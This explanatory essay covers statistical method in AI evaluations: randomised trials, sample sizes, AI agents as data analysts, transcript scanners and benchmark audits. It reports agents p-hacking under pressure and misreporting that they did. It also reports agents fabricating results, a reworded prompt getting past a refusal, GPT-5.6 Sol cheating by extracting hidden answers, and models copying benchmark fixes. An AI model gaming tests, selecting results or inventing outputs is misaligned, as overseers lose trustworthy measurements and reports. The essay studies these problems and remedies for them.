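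Someone could also try 20 seeds and keep the list that suits model A. One AI experiment, *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), ruled this out. The researchers sealed their plan, then waited for a public source to publish a random value. A fixed formula combined that value with the sealed plan to decide the order within 16 pairs of conditions. Nobody could know the assignment in advance, and anyone could recompute it afterwards. This suits experiments on models, but in a trial with people, recruiters could also compute every future assignment, so a website that reveals one assignment at a time is safer.

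### Randomising tasks and randomising people

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), METR, a US non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, randomly assigned 246 tasks to be done with or without AI tools. Sixteen developers had listed the tasks, which were real work on software projects they knew well. The tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. Each developer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between developers largely cancelled out. The developers listed the tasks before learning the assignments, so they couldn't save the easy ones for AI.

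In February 2026 METR reported problems with this design in a follow-up study. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they were holding back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The raw results now suggested a speed-up, but METR considered them unreliable.

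Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time on four of them and makes no difference to the rest. A trial of all ten would find a saving of 20 per cent. If the developer withholds those four for fear of having to do them without AI, the trial will find no saving. Randomisation can't fix this, because the developer selects the tasks before they are assigned. Evaluators could ask developers to log the tasks they withhold, which would at least show how many are missing.

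In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Randomising tasks instead of people would have worked badly, because someone who has learned a technique with a model's help can't unlearn it for the next task. About 5 per cent of the language-model group and 7 per cent of the internet-only group completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant.

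The main analysis kept everyone in their randomly assigned group, including people who dropped out. If struggling participants left one group more often and the researchers excluded them, that group would look better than it was. Analysts can make many other choices once they have the data, so the team specified its main comparison in advance.

### Chance in benchmarks

Chance enters benchmarks through the order of answers and the variation between runs, even though benchmarks don't assign people. Zhao and colleagues asked six models to write 1,000 medical multiple-choice questions each, with the right answers spread evenly over A, B, C and D, but none of them spread the answers evenly. GPT-OSS-120B put 54.6 per cent of the right answers at C and 4.5 per cent at A, so a target model that always answered C would score 54.6 per cent without reading the questions. A program can shuffle the options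 afterwards, as well as the order in which a grader sees two answers.

Repeated runs deal with the fact that a model may solve a task on Monday and fail it on Tuesday. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench, which an AI agent carries out through a computer's command line, 15 times each in three batches. That makes 1,335 runs, but it isn't the same as 1,335 tasks. If V is the variance in success rates between tasks, W the average variance between runs of the same task, n the number of tasks and k the number of runs per task, then

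variance of the average score = V/n + W/(nk)

Extra runs shrink only the second part. Suppose a model succeeds 64 per cent of the time, with V at 0.13 and W at 0.10. For its score on these 89 tasks alone, where V doesn't matter, going from one run to 15 narrows the 95 per cent margin from 6.6 points to 1.7. For its score on the wider population of similar tasks, the margin narrows only from 10 points to 7.7. Narrowing it further requires more tasks.

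The formula also assumes that runs of the same task are independent. If the provider's servers are overloaded one afternoon, every run that afternoon may score lower. Spreading the batches over time makes it less likely that one bad period determines the score, though three batches give only a rough idea of how much conditions vary. Evaluators comparing two models should run both in every batch, in shuffled order, so that they are less likely to mistake a temporary server problem for a difference between the models.

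*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for asking chatbots the same question many times, recommends simulating the experiment before running it, with the dependence between queries included, and counting how often the analysis detects an effect of the expected size. NIST's AI 800-3 recommends the same approach.

### Sample sizes and protocols

A language model can calculate how many participants a trial needs, and older models already did this fairly well on textbook problems. Sebo and Wang (2025), in *ChatGPT's performance in sample size estimation*, tested GPT-4o twice on 24 such problems. Its average error was about 3 per cent, and each time two or three answers were off by more than 10 per cent. It underestimated the number needed more often than it overestimated it, and a trial that is too small can miss a real effect.

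Repeating the question doesn't catch every mistake. In *ChatGPT as a Tool for Biostatisticians*, ChatGPT made the same error in every session when it applied Schoenfeld's formula, which gives the number of events, such as deaths, that a survival study needs. It didn't account for how participants were divided between the groups. With equal groups, leaving the term for this division out of the formula entirely would cut the required number of events to a quarter. After the researchers pointed out the mistake, ChatGPT's answers ranged from 311 to 350, compared with 334 from standard software.

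As with randomisation, it helps to let the model handle the conversation and leave the calculation to tested software. PowerGPT, for example, asks about the study, suggests a statistical test and passes the numbers to a statistical program. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Clinical Trial Design through AI*, randomly assigned 36 people to use PowerGPT or traditional methods without AI. Of the sample sizes they completed, 94.1 per cent were right with PowerGPT and 55.4 per cent without it. Counting unfinished questions as wrong widens the gap, to about 93 per cent with PowerGPT and 43 per cent without it.

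PowerGPT's makers ran this trial, and three of them set the correct answers. Their significance tests compared pooled answers, although each person answered eight questions, so the stated margins are probably too narrow. The groups were also uneven by chance. Eight of the 18 people in the comparison group had used similar software before, compared with two of the 17 analysed in the PowerGPT group. That should have helped the comparison group, and the gap in results is large enough that it would probably remain under a better analysis. The trial doesn't show whether PowerGPT works better than an ordinary chatbot.

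Correct arithmetic isn't enough if the assumptions are wrong. For two groups with expected success rates p₁ and p₂, and an average of p̄, the biology trial's sample size follows from

n per group = [1.645√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 1.282√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The first constant allows a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in a one-sided test, and the second gives a 90 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. Hong and colleagues expected success rates of 18.8 and 40.4 per cent, which gives 75 people per group. The calculation was right, but the tasks proved much harder than expected. About 7 per cent of people succeeded without a model, so detecting even a doubling of that rate would have taken roughly 350 people per group. A language model could have done the arithmetic, but correcting the expected success rates would have required better pilot data.

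Benchmarks built from real trials test more of the planning. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and developing large language models using one million clinical trials*, gave models a trial's aims and asked multiple-choice questions about its design. OpenAI's o3-mini chose the right treatment groups 89 per cent of the time and the right eligibility criteria 84 per cent, but the right outcome to measure only 69 per cent. Construct validity depends most on the choice of outcome, so evaluators have good reason to make that choice themselves. The scores measure agreement with past researchers' choices, which weren't always the best, and the models tested are now old.

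Sample-size errors were also much larger than on the textbook problems. GPT-4o missed the planned enrolment by 452 people on average. Some of that error may reflect budgets and recruitment limits that formulas leave out, and a few very large trials can dominate the average.

Drafting is easier to check than design. In *ChatGPT as a Tool for Biostatisticians*, the model wrote usable protocol text but got the sample-size calculation wrong. A statistician should therefore recalculate every figure in such a protocol, even if the text reads well.

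SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, both published in 2020, list what the protocol and the final report should contain when a trial tests an AI system. Both cover details such as the system's version, the data it receives and how people use its output. Neither requires researchers to disclose that a language model calculated the sample size or drafted the protocol. Under the general CONSORT 2025 standard, a report should state who generated the random sequence and by what method, so a complete report would have to mention a model that wrote the list. The company could still follow both AI guidelines in full without disclosing that a sibling of model A had planned the rest of the trial.

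## Studies of AI systems as data analysts

Even in a well-planned trial, someone must turn the raw results into a conclusion. In the hypothetical medical test, the sibling of model A can read the marks, write and run the analysis code, and draft the finding. Recent studies suggest that the main danger is selection, where the agent tries several reasonable analyses and reports the one with the best result.

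### Ten analyses of one comparison

Suppose models A and B are equally good. The analyst has to decide whether a refusal counts as a wrong answer, whether to keep ambiguous questions, whether incomplete answers earn half marks and whether every topic gets equal weight. These four choices allow 16 defensible analyses. If the company chooses one analysis in advance, it will find a statistically significant lead for A only 2.5 per cent of the time, because half of the false positives from a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level favour B.

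If the sibling runs ten analyses and reports the one that most favours A, a false lead becomes more likely. The chance would be 22 per cent (1 − 0.975¹⁰) if the analyses were unrelated, but analyses of the same answers tend to agree. If their results correlate at 0.8, the chance is about 9 per cent with ten analyses and about 18 per cent with a hundred. The report would contain one sensible, correctly calculated analysis, so a reader who checked it would find nothing wrong.

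Searching through many analyses for a statistically significant result is called p-hacking, after the p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. People did this long before AI, but their working hours limited how far they could search, and AI has removed that limit. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) had AI agents try 100 analyses each before reporting one, which took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68 per agent. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes the same change in A/B tests, which are randomised comparisons of two versions of a product.

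### LLM hacking

The choices can start before the analysis, when a model labels the data. Suppose the company wants to know whether A tells people to see a doctor more often than B does. A language model can label thousands of answers, but the company has to choose the model and write the prompt. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) calls wrong conclusions that result from such choices "LLM hacking", whether or not anyone intends them.

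In one study, researchers collected 13 million labels from 18 models on 37 labelling tasks taken from 21 published social science studies. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. A conclusion counted as wrong if it differed from the one the reference labels supported. With a reasonable model and prompt chosen at random, about 31 per cent of conclusions were wrong for the best models and 50 per cent for the smallest. Missed effects were more common than false ones. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5 per cent for detecting humour to over 65 per cent for classifying political ideology with some models.

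By deliberately choosing among the models and prompts in the experiment, someone could produce a false effect for 94.4 per cent of the hypotheses that had no real one, hide 98.1 per cent of the real effects, and reverse the direction of 68.3 per cent of them. Yet prompt wording accounted for less than 1 per cent of the explained variation in risk. Probably no wording is reliably better than another, but each changes a few labels, so someone who tries several can keep the one that gives the result they want.

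The 31 per cent figure is high partly because errors were counted strictly. When the p-value was close to 0.05, error rates approached 70 per cent, because a few changed labels can change whether a result is significant. A second team of human labellers would presumably reverse some of those conclusions too. The models are also at least a year old. But the problem went beyond borderline cases, since analyses using the AI labels often got the size of an effect wrong even when they correctly detected it.

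Human labels gave the best protection against false effects. With just 100 human labels and no AI labels, the false-positive rate was around 10 per cent, compared with 30 to 40 per cent when the researchers mixed human and AI labels without a correction. Statistical corrections for the labeller's errors brought false positives down to the expected rate but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points.

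Rerunning the labelling doesn't reveal whether a researcher chose the model and prompt for the result they gave. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that the same model and prompt may give much the same labels again. The remedy in its title is to preregister the study for the next model, since nobody can try out prompts on a model that doesn't exist yet.

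### One dataset, many AI analysts

Social scientists have sometimes given one dataset to many human teams to see how much the conclusions depend on the analyst. In one project, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, and even the direction of the estimated effect varied between teams. AI agents can repeat these expensive projects at low cost.

In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of US stock-market data and six questions, such as how trading volume had changed. The middle half of the answers on volume spanned 10.7 percentage points a year. One choice, whether to count volume in dollars or in shares, explained 95 per cent of the variance. Among agents that made the same choice, the middle half spanned at most 0.25 points. Most of the disagreement therefore came from agents measuring slightly different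 things, and a more precise question would have prevented it.

Written reviews by other AI agents barely changed the spread of the agents' answers. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports brought their answers much closer together, but largely because they imitated those reports. In trial runs where agents weren't isolated from each other, they found and copied each other's files. Agreement between AI analysts is therefore weak evidence unless they worked separately, and even then they may share a blind spot. The 150 agents considered a narrower range of methods than human teams had.

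*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports 4,946 analyses by four models on three datasets, including one from METR's randomised trial of AI coding tools. The researchers specified the quantity to estimate and varied the instructions, from calling the hypothesis implausible to openly encouraging p-hacking. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was higher under the second of these instructions than the first, by 34 percentage points on a dataset about television news and by 66 on METR's trial. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference. The results show that even a randomised trial is open to selection in the analysis.

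Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the four AI analysts, also audited the full record of each analysis and rejected a third of them. It rejected 57 per cent of the analyses done with the strongest instruction and 23 per cent of those done with a neutral one. Excluding the rejected analyses narrowed the gap in conclusions but didn't close it. Sonnet 4.5 rejected 18 per cent of its own analyses and 26 to 48 per cent of the other models', which could reflect either better work by Sonnet 4.5 or a preference for its own work.

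### When the user wants a result

Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". A single, properly conducted test would give a significant result 5 per cent of the time. Four leading agents reported one 54 to 98 per cent of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54 per cent and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88 per cent. The request didn't mention p-hacking, but it left the agent to choose what to test. Some agents corrected for the number of tests they had run, but this didn't solve the problem because they had also used the data to decide which tests to include.

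An agent can also change its conclusion even when its estimates barely change. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex on the immigration question. With a neutral prompt, Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs. When the prompt asked it to select the defensible results closest to the hypothesis, it reached that conclusion in 18 of 20 runs, although its estimates hardly moved on average. Codex reached it in 3 of 20 runs with the neutral prompt and 5 of 20 with the other, a difference that could easily be chance.

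The difference in Claude Code seems to come from missing decision rules, such as a requirement that at least four of six outcomes show a significant negative effect. With the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans contained an explicit rule, compared with 8 under pressure. Twelve of the pressured plans gave no criterion for the verdict, and at least ten of those runs concluded in favour of the hypothesis, which an evaluator who compared only the estimates would have missed.

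The evidence is mixed on whether telling an agent that it holds a belief is enough to bias its analysis. Miao and colleagues told agents that they held a pro- or anti-immigration view but asked them to analyse the data rigorously. The gap between the two groups' estimates was 72 per cent as large as the gap between human teams with opposing views. A smaller gap remained when the researchers shuffled the data so that immigration had no relation to attitudes. Using data from the same survey, Alizadeh and colleagues found that an anti-immigration belief did not detectably shift agents' estimates.

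Differences in design could explain the conflict. Miao and colleagues compared agents with opposite beliefs, let them see their earlier results over ten rounds, and used only the analysis each agent finally chose. Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with a neutral prompt and averaged all the estimates in a run. In Miao and colleagues' study, the two groups' results were nearly the same in round one but then diverged, and the final choice widened the gap. A belief may therefore matter mainly when the agent can look at results repeatedly and then choose an analysis.

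Reviewers had little chance of catching this, because they saw only a summary of the chosen analysis, not the other 99. An AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 analyses. Most of the human reviewers found no major error in 31 of a sample of 40.

Some users of the A/B testing system asked whether any seven-day period showed a significant result, and the agent sometimes recommended removing unfavourable days. Agents may refuse a blunt request to p-hack, but *Learnings and Pitfalls* cites an experiment by Asher and colleagues in which rewording the request got past the refusal.

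Pressure can also lead agents to fabricate results even as their average accuracy rises. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), researchers asked agents to recompute published results and nudged them towards the published numbers. Claude Code's accuracy rose from 93.4 to 94.1 per cent, and Codex's from 62.1 to 74.1 per cent. But when an analysis couldn't be completed, both agents stopped reporting this and invented outputs using numbers from the published paper.

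### Plans, logs, blinding and reruns

Registering a plan in advance is the most direct way to prevent selection. If the company commits to one main analysis before anyone sees the marks, it can't later switch to one of the other nine. With an AI analyst, the plan should also fix the decision rule, the model that labels the data and its prompt. In Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment, Claude Code ran 2.6 times as many analyses as its plans implied, so the company also has to check that the agent followed the plan.

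A log of every analysis lets readers see how unusual the reported one is. Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, the probability that another reasonable analysis of the same data would produce a claim at least as extreme. If 3 of 100 logged analyses give A a lead at least as large as the reported one, the m-value is about 0.03, and readers should suspect selection. The software, rather than the agent, should keep the log because Gunsilius and colleagues found that agents sometimes selected results while claiming they hadn't. A log can still miss choices that its categories don't cover. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of the 1,120 choices Bertran and colleagues recovered from their analysts' work didn't fit a fixed list.

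Blinding means replacing the models' names with codes until the analysis is final. The sibling then can't favour A if it sees only the marks, since the style of the answers might identify A. It can still search for a difference in either direction, and with ten unrelated analyses it would find a false one 40 per cent of the time. Blinding therefore works best with a registered plan.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a study of cheating by AI agents, used blinded labelling. Two models from different companies labelled the agents' answers without being shown which condition had produced each one. The main outcome, whether an agent cheated, came directly from its code and required no judgement. For another part of the study, the researchers had to replace Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a labeller because its provider's service blocked most of the prompts. This is an example of technical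 dependence, since a provider's filter can determine which model does the labelling.

A second party can rerun the analysis, but the problems they can detect depend on what they receive. Rerunning the company's code would expose invented numbers, but not that a result had been selected from several analyses. Giving the second party only the question and the raw data is a better test of selection, though some disagreement is then normal. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents rewrite the analysis code of published social science papers. The best three agents' results matched the original direction over 85 per cent of the time and fell within the original 95 per cent interval over 70 per cent of the time.

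Because an AI analyst is software, the second party can also rerun the analyst itself. Gunsilius and colleagues rerun the agent on random parts of the data and count how often it chooses the same analysis. They then compare the parts where that analysis looks as favourable as it did originally with all the parts:

λ = (share of favourable parts where the agent chooses the analysis) / (share of all parts where it does)

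In simplified form, the corrected p-value is λ times the reported one. If the agent chooses an analysis on 20 per cent of all parts but on 50 per cent of the favourable ones, λ is 2.5, and a p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.075, which is no longer significant. In simulations, the correction reduced the false-alarm rate to nearly 5 per cent. The method requires many reruns and an agent that behaves consistently, and it can't correct for a person who rewrites the prompt after seeing the results.

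Cheap analysis also lets researchers check many alternatives openly. Gao and Xiao designed a system in which one agent lists the possible analyses of a published paper, another rejects the invalid ones before any results exist, a third runs the rest, and a fourth checks the work. They applied it to ten papers for tens of dollars each. Five of the papers included a claim of robustness that their own data didn't support. The system's findings depend heavily on the agent that decides which analyses are valid, and in three cases it rejected the analysis behind the paper's headline result. Experts would need to check those decisions before anyone treats the original result as wrong.

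### From transcripts to counts

An evaluation of AI agents can produce thousands of transcripts, and the transcript of a single task can run to hundreds of steps. Evaluators increasingly use language models to read the transcripts and find out how often agents refused, cheated or crashed.

UK AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes an open-source tool for analysing transcripts. AISI built the tool with Meridian Labs on top of Inspect, AISI's platform for running evaluations. An evaluator starts with a broad question, such as whether the scores are trustworthy, and reads some transcripts by hand. They then narrow the question to a signal visible in the text, such as the agent calling a tool that doesn't exist. A program called a scanner looks for that signal in every transcript and records the result, so the evaluator can count the cases.

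Transluce, a non-profit research lab, makes a similar tool called Docent. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes a workflow in which a model applies a written rubric to one transcript at a time, for example to check whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist. A later step groups the answers by cause. For a vague term such as "cheating", Docent helps the user write a detailed procedure for the model to follow, and people can add their own labels to individual runs. According to Transluce's *Docent Agent*, the final report cites every run behind each claim.

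Citations help a reader find false alarms but not missed cases. Suppose agents cheated in 100 of 10,000 transcripts, and a scanner catches 90 of these but also flags 2 per cent of the honest ones. It flags 288 transcripts, more than two-thirds of them wrongly. If staff check 100 flagged transcripts and find 31 real cases, they can estimate that about 90 of the 288 are real, but they learn nothing about the cases the scanner missed. If they also check 200 unflagged transcripts and find no cheating, the scanner could still have missed up to about 145 cases.

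In its guidance, AISI tells evaluators to compare a subset of the scanner's results with a ground truth. One person can do this for an objective question, such as whether the code ran, but judging whether an output was harmful may require several people. The guidance gives no accuracy figures for the scanners.

On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 points lower than its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex. According to a summary of Transluce's work on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, Docent traced the drop to time-outs, which affected 49 per cent of the newer model's runs and 29 per cent of the older one's. Some questions, such as how many runs timed out, don't need a model's judgement because a simple program can answer them reliably. Showing that time-outs caused the whole drop is harder, but rerunning both models with a longer time limit would test this directly.

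### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol whose result changed more than twentyfold depending on how METR treated one category of runs. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they take people. The test uses over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

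GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

METR normally counts runs in which the model cheats as failures, but it also calculated the time horizon in two other ways. To see why the choice matters, suppose that in ten runs on long tasks the model succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four.

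| Treatment of cheating runs | Success rate in the invented set | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 3 of 10 (30%) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 3 of 6 (50%) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | 7 of 10 (70%) | over 270 hours | none given |

The success rate on long tasks in the invented set is below, at or above one half, depending on the rule, so the estimated time horizon would be shorter than, equal to or longer than those tasks.

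Each rule depends on an assumption about what the model would have done without cheating. Counting the cheating runs as failures assumes that it would never have succeeded, which probably understates its ability. Counting them as successes gives it credit for work it didn't do. Discarding them assumes that it would have done as well on those runs as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats more when a task is hard. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide.

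METR's post doesn't explain how its staff identified the cheating runs or whether a language model helped, and it gives no error rate. Even the 11.3-hour figure depends on this step, because every missed case of cheating counts as a success and every false alarm counts as a failure. If a model read the runs first, human labels on a sample of flagged and unflagged runs would show how far its mistakes could move the estimate. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It based its judgement that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and partly on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

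## Audits of benchmarks: who finds the faults, and which faults are found

METR had to decide which of GPT-5.6 Sol's successes to believe. People who audit benchmarks face a similar problem with the test itself, because a faulty answer key or scoring program can fail a right answer or pass a wrong one. In 2026 auditors using AI models found serious faults in two well-known coding benchmarks and one mathematics benchmark. OpenAI ran the two coding audits while its models competed on both benchmarks, and it had paid for the mathematics benchmark.

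### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 coding tasks, each taken from a problem that programmers reported and fixed in one of 12 open-source projects. The target model gets the report and the unfixed code, and passes if its fix satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI created the set in 2024, after three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark.

Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to determine whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tests. The auditors picked 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every fault they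 flagged. The reviewers confirmed serious faults in at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 tasks, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500.

In about 49 of these tasks, the tests required details that the description did not specify. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, so a working fix that used another name failed. In about 26 others, the tests checked for extra features. One task described a single bug, but its tests covered three that the original programmer had fixed together. The remaining seven had various other faults.

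OpenAI also found passes that models may not have deserved. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points on the full benchmark. In one of them, it used knowledge of the project's later release notes in its written reasoning. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns, while an AI judge rated how much they remembered. GPT-5 could see the official fix, so a second judge checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models could recall official fixes or exact details of the descriptions for some tasks. OpenAI published examples but no rate for each model, so readers can't tell which model's score benefited most.

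OpenAI didn't publish corrected scores. It stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro.

### SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro uses longer tasks from the same kind of source. On its 731 public tasks, the pass rate of leading models rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30 per cent of these tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

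This time an automated filter made the first selection, flagging 286 tasks after examining the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. Two separate reviews then covered those tasks. In the first, agents built on OpenAI's Codex ran the tests and inspected the code several times per task, and a researcher made the final decision from their summaries, finding 200 broken tasks. In the second, five engineers studied each task and formed their own view before consulting the AI analysis. They found 249 broken tasks.

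Most of the difference between the two counts comes from tests that are too easy to pass. The engineers chose this as the most common fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1 per cent in the agent review. Without those tasks, the totals are close, at about 25 per cent for the engineers and 23 per cent for the agents. If the engineers were right, the agents were nearly as good as people at finding tests that were unfair to the model, but missed more than half of those that were too easy. Tests that are too easy may be harder to find because they produce only a pass, without the visible clue of a sensible solution that got an error message.

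OpenAI doesn't report a check of the other 445 tasks, so both counts leave out any faults that the filter missed. The best model passed 80.3 per cent of the tasks, or 587. Even the agents' lower count of broken tasks leaves only 531 sound ones, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. It may have guessed an unstated requirement in some of these, and benefited from a weak test or a remembered answer in others.

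Other companies found more problems when they examined successful runs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' stored history. Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own model, used an agent to audit successful runs, and the software vendor Hyrax (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 had looked up the fix in 63 per cent of its successes. When Cursor blocked access to the history and restricted the web, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent. Looked-up fixes had accounted for about 55 points of the original score, so the 14-point drop suggests that the model could solve most of those tasks without looking up the answer.

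### Why checking only failures raises scores

Suppose model A passes 700 of 1,000 tasks and fails 300, but the tests are wrong about 70 of the passes and 60 of the failures. A really solved 690 tasks. The table shows A's score after different audits, if the auditors reverse every wrong verdict they find.

| Audit | Tasks checked | A's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 70% |
| Every failure | 300 | 76% |
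| 100 random failures and 100 random passes | 200 | about 69%, plus or minus 4 points |

In the random sample, the auditors would expect to find 20 wrong verdicts among the failures and 10 among the passes. Scaled up to the full benchmark, these become 60 wrongful failures and 70 wrongful passes, so the corrected number of passes is 700 + 60 − 70 = 690. Prediction-powered inference makes the same kind of correction, with an AI grader in place of the tests.

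The audit of failures checks more tasks and finds only real faults, but it leaves the score further from the true value than no audit would. Deleting the 60 faulty tasks instead of reversing the verdicts would give 74.5 per cent, which is also too high.

Auditing only the tasks that one model fails can distort comparisons between models, as can choosing new test questions by a model's failures. For example, a test might require a function name that the task doesn't state, and that o3 usually guesses but Claude models don't. An audit of o3's failures would miss this task, so the fault would keep lowering Claude models' scores after the benchmark was repaired. OpenAI avoided this problem by abandoning SWE-bench Verified instead of publishing a repaired version, but anyone who deletes the 82 tasks and ranks models on the rest would face it.

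### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of difficult, mostly unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote and checked for Epoch AI, a research institute. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research level. The target model submits a short program that returns its answer.

For its earlier analysis, *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2 per cent of the problems and assumed 10 per cent to be cautious. The true share was much higher. On 11 May 2026, Epoch announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were right but promised a thorough human review before it released new scores. According to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), on 12 June it corrected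 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 per cent of the original 350.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose and the rankings stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 led the new version with 87 per cent on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88 per cent on Tier 4. GPT-5.4 Pro had earlier set a record on the old version with 50 and 38 per cent. Because these are different models, the gap between their scores doesn't measure the effect of the corrections.

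Unlike the audit of SWE-bench Verified, this review wasn't limited to problems that one model had failed. Scores would probably have risen however the problems were chosen, because a wrong answer key in mathematics nearly always counts against the model. A model benefits from a wrong key only if it makes a mistake that produces exactly the same answer. A rise in scores after a repair therefore doesn't by itself show that the search for faults was one-sided.

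Checking the answer keys doesn't reveal problems that are easier than intended. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch's preliminary analysis of the successful solution suggested that the model had found a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work.

Retesting only some models can also bias a correction. In January 2026 Epoch AI fixed the wording of a Tier 4 problem and retested only models that had scored above 10 per cent, according to the changelog of *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Weaker models could not gain the point. The effect was small, since one of 48 problems is worth about 2 percentage points, but the same shortcut would matter more in a correction of 135 problems.

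### The case for AI auditors

FrontierMath provides strong evidence that AI can find errors that experts miss. Mathematicians had vetted the problems, yet a large share of the errors went unnoticed until the AI-assisted review. Based on its coding audit, OpenAI similarly argues that models can now inspect tests and failed attempts in more depth than was practical before.

The AI that finds an error doesn't need to be independent if people can confirm the error themselves. If a model points out a missing minus sign, a mathematician can check it, whichever company made the model. Independence matters more for errors that a model overlooks because it makes the same mistake as the answer key. People would have to check a random sample of unflagged problems to estimate how many such errors there are, as with transcript scanners.

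Epoch's two announcements don't name the model that searched for errors, which would also be useful for readers to know. The commentator abvx writes in *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall* that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reportedly found many of the errors.

### OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath

When Epoch introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, the public didn't know that OpenAI had paid for it. The following month, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored just over 25 per cent, while other leading models scored less than 2 per cent, as Fortune (2025) reported. Epoch disclosed the funding at that point, but not its terms. In January 2025 a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew wider attention to the arrangement and said that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about it.

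Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions except for a planned holdout set. Epoch could test any model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder for openness. Epoch also acknowledged that, even under the contract, it could have told the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work.

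OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Outsiders can't verify such a promise. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10 per cent, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. This doesn't show that OpenAI had cheated, because the December model was a pre-release version, the set of problems had changed, and OpenAI may have used more computing power.

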